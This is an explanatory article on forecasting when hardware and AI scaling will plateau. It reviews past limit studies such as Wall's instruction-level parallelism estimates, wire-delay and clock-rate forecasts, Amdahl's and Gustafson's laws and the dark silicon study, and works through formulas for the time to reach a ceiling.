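# Forecasting when hardware and algorithmic scaling will plateau, and how past limit studies fared

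## What a plateau forecast claims

A plateau forecast is a prediction that a growing quantity will stop growing, or nearly stop, at or before a level the forecaster names. Researchers have published such forecasts about computers for more than fifty years, including limits on the number of instructions a processor can execute at once, the number of processors worth putting on one chip, and how small a transistor can get. AI researchers now publish similar limits on how much computing can go into training a model and on the savings that better training methods can still bring. These forecasts matter because developers have improved AI models largely by using more computing. In an analysis that covers the period up to May 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI, attributed about two-thirds of a decade's gains in language models to larger scale.

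### The quantities

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though this doubling is not a mathematical necessity. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the component count of the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, and he extrapolated the trend to about 64,000 components in 1975. Moore (1995) recounted in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that chips over that decade stayed close to the trend. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, describes the law as an expectation around which the industry organised its investment.

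Dennard scaling explains why smaller transistors also made computers faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed in 1974 that engineers can lower a transistor's voltage in proportion to its size. When each side shrinks to 0.7 of its length, twice as many transistors fit on the chip, and each switches about 40% faster and draws half the power, so the whole chip runs no hotter. The computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, in Muehlhauser's interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*, dates the end of this rule to the mid-2000s. Clock speeds stalled around then, while transistor counts kept doubling.

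A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and chip speed is the number of FLOP a chip performs per second. For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies roughly 290 billion tokens. GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

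In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for the first model to 47% for the last. Because text is partly unpredictable, even the best possible model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. OpenAI does not know how large it is for this dataset.

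Algorithmic efficiency improves when a model needs less compute to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% range roughly 5 to 14 months), a 2.7-fold gain per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar figure, about 3.2-fold a year, from the falling price of running trained models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Gains between individual models can be more abrupt. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.

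Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as the reference year's counts as 3 × 10²⁶. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold growth a year. The measure is convenient but somewhat unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its estimated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the move to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. The savings from both depend on the size of the run, so no single multiplier fits both small and large models.

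### Four meanings of "plateau"

Strictly, a plateau is a lasting fall in a quantity's growth rate to near zero. People who say progress has hit a wall often mean something else, which would take different evidence to support.

A forecast plateau may be a hard ceiling, a level that the quantity cannot exceed. Moore gave an example in 1995. The semiconductor industry's sales had equalled about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the existing trend they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and all of world output by the middle of the century. Growth at that pace therefore had to end. This calculation gives only the latest possible date for the slowdown. Moore expected it far sooner and would have been surprised by a share much above 1%.

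A slowdown is a weaker claim than a plateau, because growth continues at a lower rate. In 1975 Moore lowered his own forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years. Part of the earlier gain had come from packing components more tightly, and the densest chips had no empty space left. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a 32-fold increase instead of a 1,024-fold one, which is much less growth but far from a halt. Moore expected the slowdown to begin five years later because he knew of denser memory chips in preparation, but those chips never reached the market and growth slowed at once.

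AI has had slowdowns of this kind. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the lower rate, the quarterly total would still rise about a hundredfold in five years. Growth in training compute may also slow. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips.

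Falling returns are compatible with no slowdown. Each additional unit of input yields less than the one before, but buyers keep increasing the number of units. In one of Lu's worked examples, ten times the compute removes only about 14% of the reducible loss, meaning the part above the irreducible floor, and halving the reducible loss takes some 60,000 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models since 2020, the reducible loss falls by about 10% every year and halves in about seven years. The chip industry also kept increasing its inputs for decades. Moore recalled that a typical production tool cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, while the density of chips stayed on its trend. Falling returns produce a plateau only when somebody can no longer pay for the growth in inputs, or when efficiency stops improving fast enough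 to keep costs manageable. A forecaster who argues from falling returns therefore also needs an argument about money, power or efficiency.

Finally, a plateau may come from the measure itself. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they must level off even if the systems being tested keep improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are near the highest level observed. If the top models cluster well below the test's ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which later models may end. It rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

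That count depends heavily on how the index calculates statistical error. Akhtar and colleagues define the index as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score divided by the expected statistical error of that gap. To keep very large tests from dominating, they compute the error as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 90% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.94, which is very high saturation. If the error is computed from all 1,000 questions, the index drops to 0.13, which is low. When they made this change for all their benchmarks, the ranking barely moved, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

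Even a test without a maximum score can run out of tasks hard enough to measure progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this estimate has no upper bound unless the model fails some tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and METR gave no precise figures beyond that length. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Flat scores on a test without enough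 hard tasks are therefore very weak evidence that the models have plateaued.

### The parts of a forecast, and limit studies

A complete plateau forecast includes a quantity, a ceiling, a growth rate, and the conditions that the forecaster holds fixed. Moore's calculation about world output has all four. The quantity is the industry's share of output, which grows tenfold in about twenty years, and he holds both economic trends fixed. He offers two possible ceilings. One is about 1%, his own judgement of how large an industry can get, which gives a date of about 2005. The other is the arithmetic limit of 100%, which gives a date of about 2045.

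Forecasters often take their ceiling from a limit study, which calculates the best possible performance under stated assumptions. These assumptions are usually generous on purpose. For example, an engineer might assume that every program divides perfectly among a chip's processors, then calculate how much faster the chip could run. If this idealised chip gains only a factor of four, no real chip of the same design will gain more.

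The words "of the same design" matter because a limit study shows only that a quantity cannot exceed L if assumptions A hold. A later measurement above L usually means that A no longer holds, and the original calculation may have been correct. A design shift is a change in how engineers build a system that removes such an assumption. Esmaeilzadeh found that adding processors to a chip would not sustain the historical growth in performance, and he told Muehlhauser that this holds "without a breakthrough in process technology or microarchitecture". When asked how likely a breakthrough was, he gave no probability. He knew of no technology ready to replace large-scale silicon manufacturing, but he called specialised chips, including graphics processors, a promising direction.

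Turning a limit study into a forecast requires the further premise that A will hold until the quantity reaches L. The study cannot establish that premise, which is the source of much of the disagreement about past ceilings. A ceiling can also be too high to matter. Genewein and colleagues caution that the fundamental physical and mathematical limits on AI may lie far above the practical ones. Where several limits apply, the one the quantity reaches first is the binding constraint, and it alone determines the date of the plateau.

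### The time to a ceiling

Suppose that a quantity stands at x today and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it stands at x · gᵗ, and it meets the ceiling L when x · gᵗ = L. Dividing by x and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(L/x) / ln(g)

Moore's figures provide a check. They show a tenfold rise in 19 years, from 0.1% in 1986 to 1% in 2005. At that rate, the three tenfold increases from 0.1% to 100% take 57 years, which is t. Counting from 1986 gives 2043, which agrees with his "middle of the century".

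The forecast date depends on the ceiling only through its logarithm, so a large error in the ceiling may move the date only a little. If the true ceiling is ten times the estimate, the date moves by ln(10)/ln(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor. For training compute, at 4.5-fold growth a year (the middle of Epoch AI's range of four to five), this is 2.30/1.50, or about 1.5 years. For a quantity that doubles every 2.5 years, g is 1.32 and the same error moves the date by about 8 years. For AI chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds has risen 49% a year since 2023, it moves the date by about 6 years.

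| Quantity | Yearly growth factor g | Shift in date if the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 | 1.0 years |
| Training compute | 4.5 | 1.5 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 5.8 years |
| Transistors per chip, doubling every 2 years | 1.41 | 6.6 years |
| Any quantity that doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 8.3 years |

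If a forecast's ceiling on training compute is ten times too low, correcting it therefore changes the forecast date only slightly, provided that compute keeps growing at the same rate. The same error in a ceiling on chip efficiency could invalidate the forecast.

Errors in the growth rate, unlike errors in the ceiling, scale the whole interval. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable AI models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. At these rates, reaching a ceiling 1,000 times the present level would take 5.9 and 3.6 years, respectively. The gap of more than two years exceeds the effect of a tenfold error in the ceiling, and it is wider the higher the ceiling is.

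The formula also assumes that growth continues at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling, then stops. More often, friction slows growth earlier and the curve is S-shaped. On the simplest such curve, the logistic, a quantity that starts far below its ceiling has reached only about half of it by the date the formula gives. That date is therefore best read as the earliest one, unless growth accelerates. The formula does not work at all for pretraining loss, because the fitted curves approach the floor without ever reaching it.

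Researchers have estimated ceilings by simulating processors, by writing simple formulas for chips with many processors, and by deriving limits from physics. Others have measured the chips that manufacturers sold, fitted curves to past growth, or added up the power, chips, data and money that a large training run would need. For AI, researchers can also use experiments on how loss changes with scale, as well as the record of frontier models.

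## Simulations of how fast one processor core could run

The speed of a processor core is its clock rate, in cycles per second, multiplied by the average number of instructions it completes per cycle. Programs limit the number of instructions per cycle because many instructions need the results of earlier ones. A program's instruction-level parallelism is the average number of its instructions that can run in the same cycle. Processor designers have published estimates of this number since about 1970. In 2000, a group at the University of Texas at Austin calculated a combined upper limit on clock rate and instructions per cycle.

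The best-known estimate, about five instructions per cycle for ordinary programs, held for the kind of machine it described. Chips passed the Texas group's limit within about five years. The slowdown the group predicted happened, but mostly for a reason its simulation left out.

### Packing a program into cycles

In trace-driven simulation, the researcher runs a real program and records every instruction it executes, in order, along with the memory addresses it uses and the way each branch goes. (A branch is an instruction that sends the program one way or another depending on a test.) The simulator then puts each instruction in this record, called the trace, into the earliest cycle that the dependencies allow. The parallelism is the number of instructions divided by the number of cycles. If 1,000 instructions fit into 200 cycles, it is 5.

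Because the simulator works from a recording, it can use information that no real processor would have in time, such as the outcome of every later branch. The researcher decides how much of this information the simulator may use, and the result depends heavily on that decision. Three lines of code show why. In them, r1, r7, r8 and r9 are registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor.

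```
1   r1 := memory[r9]
2   memory[r8] := r1
3   r1 := memory[r7]
```

Line 2 stores the value that line 1 loads, so it has to wait until cycle 2. No technique can remove that dependency. Line 3 might run in cycle 3, 2 or 1, depending on the processor.

Alias analysis determines whether two instructions use the same memory location. If r7 and r8 might hold the same address, line 3 might read the value that line 2 stores, so it has to wait until cycle 3. If the analysis shows that the addresses differ, line 3 can run earlier.

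Line 3 still can't run before cycle 2, because it overwrites r1, which line 2 has to read first. Line 3 doesn't use the old value of r1, so the two lines conflict only over the register's name. Register renaming gives line 3 a different physical register, so it can run in cycle 1.

Now suppose a branch between lines 2 and 3 tests r1. Because r1 is not available until cycle 2, a processor that waits for the test cannot run line 3 before cycle 3. With branch prediction, the processor guesses the outcome, runs line 3 early, and discards the result if the guess was wrong.

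### Wall's five instructions per cycle

In *Limits of Instruction-Level Parallelism*, Wall (1991) applied this method to 17 programs, including a text editor, two C compilers, a circuit-board router and a quantum chemistry calculation. The traces ranged from 1.4 million to almost 2 billion instructions. He simulated a highly idealized processor that could start 64 instructions of any kind in one cycle, finished each of them in one cycle, never waited for memory, and looked for instructions to run among 2,048 at a time.

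Wall defined five models that differ in how well they predict branches, rename registers and analyse memory addresses. The "Stupid" model does none of this, and its parallelism rarely exceeded 2. The "Fair" model predicts branches from their past behaviour, has 256 integer registers and 256 floating-point registers, and can tell memory addresses apart only in obvious cases. Its parallelism was commonly between 2 and 4. The "Good" model adds perfect analysis of memory addresses and the "Great" model adds perfect renaming, but even the Great model rarely exceeded 8. The "Perfect" model also predicts every branch correctly, and three of the numerical programs exceeded 50 under it.

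Wall found an average of around 7 and a median of around 5 for an ambitious hardware design with realistic prediction and a search window of 64 instructions. A few numerical programs pulled the average up. A design that relied more on the compiler, with a window of 2,048 instructions, raised the average to nearly 9 but left the median at about 5.

Branch prediction was the limiting factor. In the Great model, most programs did as well with a window of 32 instructions as with a larger one, while the Perfect model improved with every increase in window size. Wall's predictor kept a small counter for each branch, which went up when the program took the branch and down when it did not. Its predictions were right 92% of the time on average. Programs often contain a branch about every six instructions, so an 8% error rate means a wrong prediction about once every 75 instructions. In Wall's models,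 the processor cannot use any instruction past a wrongly predicted branch until that branch resolves. A predictor that was right 98% of the time would be wrong about once every 300 instructions.

Wall warned that any one of his simplifications could cut the expected parallelism by a third, and that together they could eliminate it. He also wrote that nobody could honestly expect parallelism of more than five, "at least without developing techniques beyond those discussed here".

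### Why other estimates ran from 2 to 158

Other researchers had reached very different numbers. Smith's 1991 paper *Beyond Claims of Free Transistors and Abundant Instruction-Level Parallelism* collected the published speedups over a machine that runs one instruction at a time. Some of them appear below, each with its most important assumption.

| Study | Speedup | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
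| Tjaden and Flynn (1970) | 1.86 | No instruction moves across a branch |
| Smith, Johnson and Horowitz (1989) | 2.30 | One realistic design with a single integer unit |
| Jouppi and Wall (1989) | 3.20 | The compiler reorders instructions only between branches |
| Wall (1991) | 5 | Realistic branch prediction, generous hardware |
| Butler and colleagues (1991) | 17 or more | Perfect branch prediction, unlimited hardware |
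| Riseman and Foster (1972) | 51 | The machine never waits for a branch |
| Nicolau and Fisher (1984) | 90 | Perfect branch prediction and alias analysis |

The 1970 and 1989 estimates are low mostly because they came from searching too short a stretch of code. Jouppi and Wall, in *Available Instruction-Level Parallelism for Superscalar and Superpipelined Machines*, concluded that many existing machines already used all the parallelism in non-numerical programs. Their compiler looked for parallelism only between one branch and the next, where there are seldom more than a few instructions to choose from. Two years later, Wall got a higher figure by letting instructions cross branches.

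The 2.30 has a different explanation, which is the design of the machine itself. Butler, Yeh and colleagues, in *Single Instruction Stream Parallelism Is Greater than Two*, rebuilt that machine in their own simulator and got about the same result, 1.7 to 2.1 instructions per cycle on integer programs. The machine could start only one integer calculation per cycle. Because nearly 38% of the instructions were integer calculations, this capped the rate at 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The fetch unit imposed a similar limit, delivering only about 2.5 useful instructions per cycle on average. Fixing these and other faults raised performance by 30% to 50%. A better-balanced design that Butler and colleagues considered reasonable to build at the time reached 2.0 to 5.8. When they removed every limit except the program's true dependencies, the rate ranged from 17 to 1,165 depending on the program. The two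 results from 1991 are compatible, because Butler's buildable machines fall at or below Wall's figures, and Butler's 17 should be compared with Wall's Perfect model.

Lam and Wilson (1992), in *Limits of Control Flow on Parallelism*, provide the clearest evidence that branches account for most of the spread. They used the same programs and the same treatment of data throughout, gave every machine unlimited hardware, and varied only the rule for branches.

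| Rule for branches | Seven non-numerical programs (harmonic mean) | Matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every branch | 2.14 | 293 |
| Predict; after an error, discard all later work | 6.80 | 36,192 |
| Discard only the work that depended on the error | 13.27 | 108,575 |
| Also follow several parts of the program at once | 39.62 | 180,632 |
| Know every outcome in advance | 158.26 | 188,470 |

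The figure of 6.80 is for a machine much like Wall's ambitious design, and it agrees with his result. A machine can go far beyond it only by following several parts of a program at once, which a single conventional core cannot do. Lam and Wilson also wrote, "It is only from low limits that we can draw interesting conclusions," a point that applies to any limit study. A high limit such as 158 does not show that anybody can build a machine that reaches it.

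The matrix column matters for AI because neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on matrix multiplication. The branches in such a program do not depend on the data, so different parts of the calculation can proceed without waiting for each other, and accelerators exploit this. Wall's simulations were sound, but the limit he found applied only to certain kinds of programs and machines. Applying his figure of five to neural networks would have produced an error of several orders of magnitude.

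The ceiling held up well for ordinary programs. In *Finding Parallelism for Future EPIC Machines*, Iyer, Ashok and colleagues tested newer programs and got results similar to the earlier ones under similar conditions. They found much more parallelism with an unlimited search window and perfect prediction, but often between instructions many thousands of places apart, too far for an ordinary core to search. Designers stopped well short of five instructions per cycle. MicroDesign Resources (1998), the publisher of an industry newsletter, reported that architects were tiring of the search for parallelism and concentrating on clock rates and caches (the fast memory on the chip). By 2006 *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a report from Berkeley, described an "ILP wall" of diminishing returns from instruction-level parallelism. It also noted that fetching data from main memory could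 take 200 cycles, a delay that Wall had set to zero in his simulations.

Some recent cores can start eight or more instructions in a cycle, but that is a peak rate, while Wall's figures of 5 and 7 are averages over whole programs. A wide core therefore does not by itself show that designers have passed his limit. If a core has passed it, the most likely reason is better branch prediction, and Wall's proviso allowed for new techniques.

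### Clock rate and slow wires

Smith also objected to the search for parallelism because transistors were becoming almost free but the wires between them were not. A processor that starts several instructions together has to compare each one with all the others in the group, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size. By his formula, four instructions need 12 comparisons and eight need 56.

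Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues forecast wire delays up to 2014 in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, the Texas study of 2000. Smaller transistors switch faster, but thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly. The researchers calculated the delays from the wire dimensions that the semiconductor industry planned for each generation. A signal needed 170 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel 5 millimetres on a 1997 chip and would need 390 on a 2014 chip, while transistors would become seven times faster. At the slowest clock rates in the study, 0.69 GHz in 1997 and about 5 GHz in 2014, the time to travel 5 millimetres would rise from about an eighth of a cycle to almost two cycles. Crossing the whole chip in 2014 would take 12 cycles or more.

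From these delays they worked out how many cycles a core would need to reach its caches, registers and instruction queues. They then simulated 500 million instructions from each of 18 standard test programs on a core similar to the Alpha 21264, a fast processor of the late 1990s. Their starting design completed 1.25 instructions per cycle, a quarter of Wall's median.

The simulations covered three clock rates. For each, the designer could either keep the components at their present size and accept longer delays, or shrink them so that they stayed quick to reach, but the choice made little difference to performance. With a 5 GHz clock in 2014, the core completed 1.06 to 1.30 instructions per cycle, or 5.3 to 6.4 billion per second. With the industry's planned clock of 13.5 GHz, it completed about 0.45 to 0.48 per cycle, or 6.0 to 6.5 billion per second. Making the clock 2.7 times as fast barely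 improved performance, because the core spent the extra cycles waiting for signals to travel along its wires.

The best combination improved performance 7.4-fold in 17 years, or 12.5% a year. At the 55% a year that Agarwal and colleagues took as the recent trend, performance would have improved 1,720-fold. They limited the 7.4-fold ceiling to "conventional microarchitectures" and expected research to do somewhat better.

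They also saw that one source of faster clocks was running out. Designers had been dividing each instruction into more and smaller steps, a technique called pipelining, so that less work remained in each cycle. Instructions that took a few cycles in the 1980s later took 20 or more, according to the magazine ACM Queue. In Intel's processors, the work per cycle fell from 53 standard gate delays in 1992 to 15 in 2000, and the group thought that fewer than 8 might be impossible, which left less than a factor of two to gain. A follow-up paper by Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, attributed half of the previous decade's clock growth of nearly 40% a year to pipelining.

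### Power stops the clock

Processors soon exceeded the numerical limit. According to the textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, processor performance on standard benchmarks grew by about 52% a year from the mid-1980s until 2003. At that rate, chips reached 7.4 times their 1997 performance by about 2002, twelve years earlier than the limit allowed. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores also reflect better compilers and design changes that the simulation held fixed, but these differences could not easily account for such a large gap.

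The predicted slowdown came at about the same time, though estimates of its size differ. Hennessy and Patterson put growth after 2003 at no more than 22% a year. Berkeley Lab found that cores in 2006 were nearly three times slower than they would have been on the old trend, which had begun to flatten in 2002. If the old trend was 52% a year, that implies cores improved by about 16% a year from 2002 to 2006. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19% a year but later thought the true rate was closer to 5%.

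Wire delay cannot be the main reason clocks stopped rising. Even in the study's slowest case, it would have let them reach about 5 GHz by 2014, and they stopped well before that. Intel cancelled its planned successor to the Pentium 4 in May 2004 (*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, 2012). Ten years later it announced a desktop chip with a base clock of 4.0 GHz, which Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* describes as only marginally faster than a Pentium 4 from 2004. The newer chip had about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in the older one, but Intel could not run them much faster.

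The obstacle was heat. A chip's power use grows with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. *The Revolution Inside the Box*, a retrospective from about 2008 on processor research, says that power therefore rises with the cube of the clock rate. A 25% faster clock needs almost twice the power. Once Dennard scaling ended and voltages stopped falling, designers were limited by how much heat an affordable desktop computer could get rid of. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock rates stalled.

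Agarwal's simulation did not include power, although processor researchers were debating it in 1998, according to *The Revolution Inside the Box*. Around 2000 many researchers, including the article's author, still expected clock speeds to keep rising and concentrated on problems such as slow wires. Wire delay did matter, since longer pipelines brought diminishing gains, as the Texas group had calculated. But manufacturers then turned to multicore chips, whose smaller cores have shorter wires, and wire delay became less pressing.

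The group was therefore right that growth would slow but largely wrong about why. It also underestimated the work done per cycle, which fell in its simulations as wires got slower. By 2014, real clock rates were below the lowest it had considered, but performance was above its ceiling, so processors must have done more work per cycle than the simulations allowed. A forecaster who studies one constraint in detail can easily miss another that limits progress first, and can underestimate how well designers will work around the one studied.

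Forecasts of continued growth did worse on clock speed. The semiconductor industry's 1999 roadmap, a joint plan for future chip generations, called for 10 GHz in 2011 and 13.5 GHz in 2014, more than three times the clock speed of Intel's 2014 chip. In 2000, Agarwal and colleagues called such rates highly unlikely. A roadmap consists partly of targets, so it is a somewhat unfair test of forecasting skill. Still, the 2005 edition projected clock rates of over 12 GHz, a year after clock rates had stalled. In slides for a 2008 USENIX conference, David Patterson compared that projection with Intel's products and showed how much the industry had changed it within two years. Until then, according to Berkeley Lab, the roadmap had been remarkably accurate.

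## Formula models of multicore chips

The ceilings on clock rate and on instructions per cycle assumed a single core, but from about 2005 manufacturers put several cores on each chip. Because power rises with roughly the cube of the clock rate, a core at 80% of its full clock draws about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51), provided its voltage can fall too. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full clock and together do 1.6 times the work. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh told Muehlhauser that many people at the time expected thousands of cores on every chip.

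A multicore chip speeds up a program only if the program has work for more than one core. Hennessy (2020), in slides on the future of processors, describes multicore as a strategy that made the programmer responsible for finding the parallelism. To estimate how much speedup this strategy could provide, researchers mostly used short formulas that calculate the largest possible speedup from a program's parallel share and a chip's resources. The oldest, Amdahl's law, is correct, but users exceeded the limits computed from it by running larger problems. The most detailed, from the 2011 dark silicon study, was broadly right about ordinary programs. However, it held chip power and area fixed, and manufacturers have since increased both.

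### Amdahl's law

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against machines with many processors. The paper has no equations. Amdahl observed that "housekeeping", the instructions that manage data, had made up about 40% of the instructions computers executed for ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however fast the rest became.

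The law that now carries his name follows in two steps. Suppose a program takes one hour on one processor, and a share f of that hour is work that divides perfectly among N processors. The parallel part then takes f/N hours, while the sequential part still takes 1 − f. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If f, the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, is 0.95, ten processors give a speedup of 6.9 and a hundred give 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 16.8. A thousand processors give only 19.6. The speedup stays below 20 however many processors are used, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

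Amdahl also made an economic argument, which has held up less well than his law. He cited statistics showing that a computer's performance grew with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine should quadruple its performance. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver 1.8 times the performance. By the 2000s, designers were using Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Under that rule, doubling a core's size makes it 1.4 times as fast, so adding a second core is better for any program that can use both cores reasonably well.

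### Gustafson's reply

For two decades, Amdahl's argument led many researchers to doubt machines with hundreds of processors. In 1986 a researcher named Karp offered $100 to anyone who could show a speedup of 200 on a real problem. A team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, did so with a 1,024-processor machine. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), the team also won the first of the prizes that Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at the National Science Foundation, had added to encourage such work.

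In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported that the team achieved speedups of 1,021 for the stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. He gave the serial share of these programs as 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors.

The calculations differ in what they hold constant. Amdahl's formula keeps the problem size fixed and gives how much sooner the work will finish. Gustafson thought almost nobody used large machines that way. A scientist who gets more processors usually chooses a finer grid or more time steps and waits about as long as before, so Gustafson fixed the run time instead. The parallel work then grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before.

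Let s be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. One processor would need s + (1 − s)N units of time for a job that the parallel machine finishes in one unit, which gives

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

With N = 1,024 and s = 0.78%, the result is 1,016, as in the fluid-flow problem.

The two formulas are consistent. On a single processor, the enlarged problem would take 1,016 units of time, of which the serial part would still be 0.0078 units, or less than a thousandth of a percent. With this much smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016. The serial share therefore depends on the size of the problem, and a ceiling computed at one size is of little use for predicting the speedup on a problem a thousand times larger.

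The Sandia team also ran the test that Amdahl's formula describes. Its full paper, *Development of parallel methods for a 1024-processor hypercube*, reports speedups of 502 to 637 with the problem size fixed, and 1,009 to 1,020 with the size per processor fixed. Even the fixed-size speedups are more than twice what Karp had asked for. They imply a serial share of 0.06% to 0.10%, including communication time. Careful programming had therefore reduced the sequential work itself to far below 13%, the level to which Amdahl had thought it would be hard to cut housekeeping.

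AI training mostly resembles Gustafson's case, because developers who get more chips usually train a larger model on more text. Amdahl's formula still applies to a developer who wants to finish the same training run in a hundredth of the time.

### One chip, several kinds of core

Hill and Marty (2008), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, applied the law to the question of how to divide one chip. They gave the designer a fixed number of units of hardware and assumed, following Pollack's rule, that a core built from r units runs √r times as fast as the smallest core. For a program with f = 0.99 on a chip of 256 units, they found these upper bounds:

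| Design | Largest speedup |
|---|---|
| 256 smallest cores | 72 |
| Equal cores of the best size | 80 |
| One large core and many small ones | 166 |
| Hardware that switches between one large core and 256 small ones | 223 |

The last figure assumes that the large core runs the sequential 1% at 16 times the basic speed and the small cores share the other 99%, so the speedup is 1/(0.01/16 + 0.99/256), or 223. Nobody knew how to build such a chip in full, but the calculation shows how much speed a program loses when its sequential part has to run on a small core, even if that part is only 1%.

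*Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era* (Sun and Chen, 2010) repeated Gustafson's objection that the model is pessimistic because it assumes a fixed workload. This criticism is fair for scientific computing but matters less for laptops, whose owners often want the same program to respond sooner.

Nine years later, Hill and Marty assessed their own model in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2017). Designers had kept improving individual cores, as the model recommended, and many chips combined a few large cores with many small ones. Intel's server chips had gone from two cores to 28 in about a decade, while doubling every two years would have given 64. Apple's MacBook Pro had gone from two cores in 2006 to four in 2017. Hill and Marty wrote that they had underestimated the spread of accelerators and the effect of the end of Dennard scaling. Their model had a hardware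 budget but no separate power budget.

### The dark silicon study

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues set a separate budget for power in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). They combined models of transistors, single cores and whole chips to estimate whether a chip in 2024 could be 32 times as fast as one from 2008, the speedup that five doublings of the core count would ideally deliver.

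The device model describes how transistors change as their nominal size falls from 45 to 8 nanometres. The group used two sets of inputs, one from the semiconductor industry's 2010 roadmap and a more conservative one from Shekhar Borkar's predictions.

| Change from 45 nm to 8 nm | Roadmap | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | × 3.85 | × 1.34 |
| Voltage | × 0.62 | × 0.84 |
| Capacitance (charge moved per volt) | × 0.08 | × 0.24 |
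| Power of the same core | × 0.12 | × 0.22 |
| Year of the 8 nm generation | 2024 | 2018 |

Power is proportional to capacitance, the square of the voltage and the clock rate, so on the roadmap's figures a core's power falls to 0.08 × 0.62² × 3.85, or about 0.12, of its original value. The core's area shrinks to (8/45)², or about 0.03, of its original value. Power per unit of area therefore rises almost fourfold on the roadmap's figures and about sevenfold on the conservative ones. Under Dennard scaling it would have stayed the same, and a designer could have filled the chip with cores and run them all.

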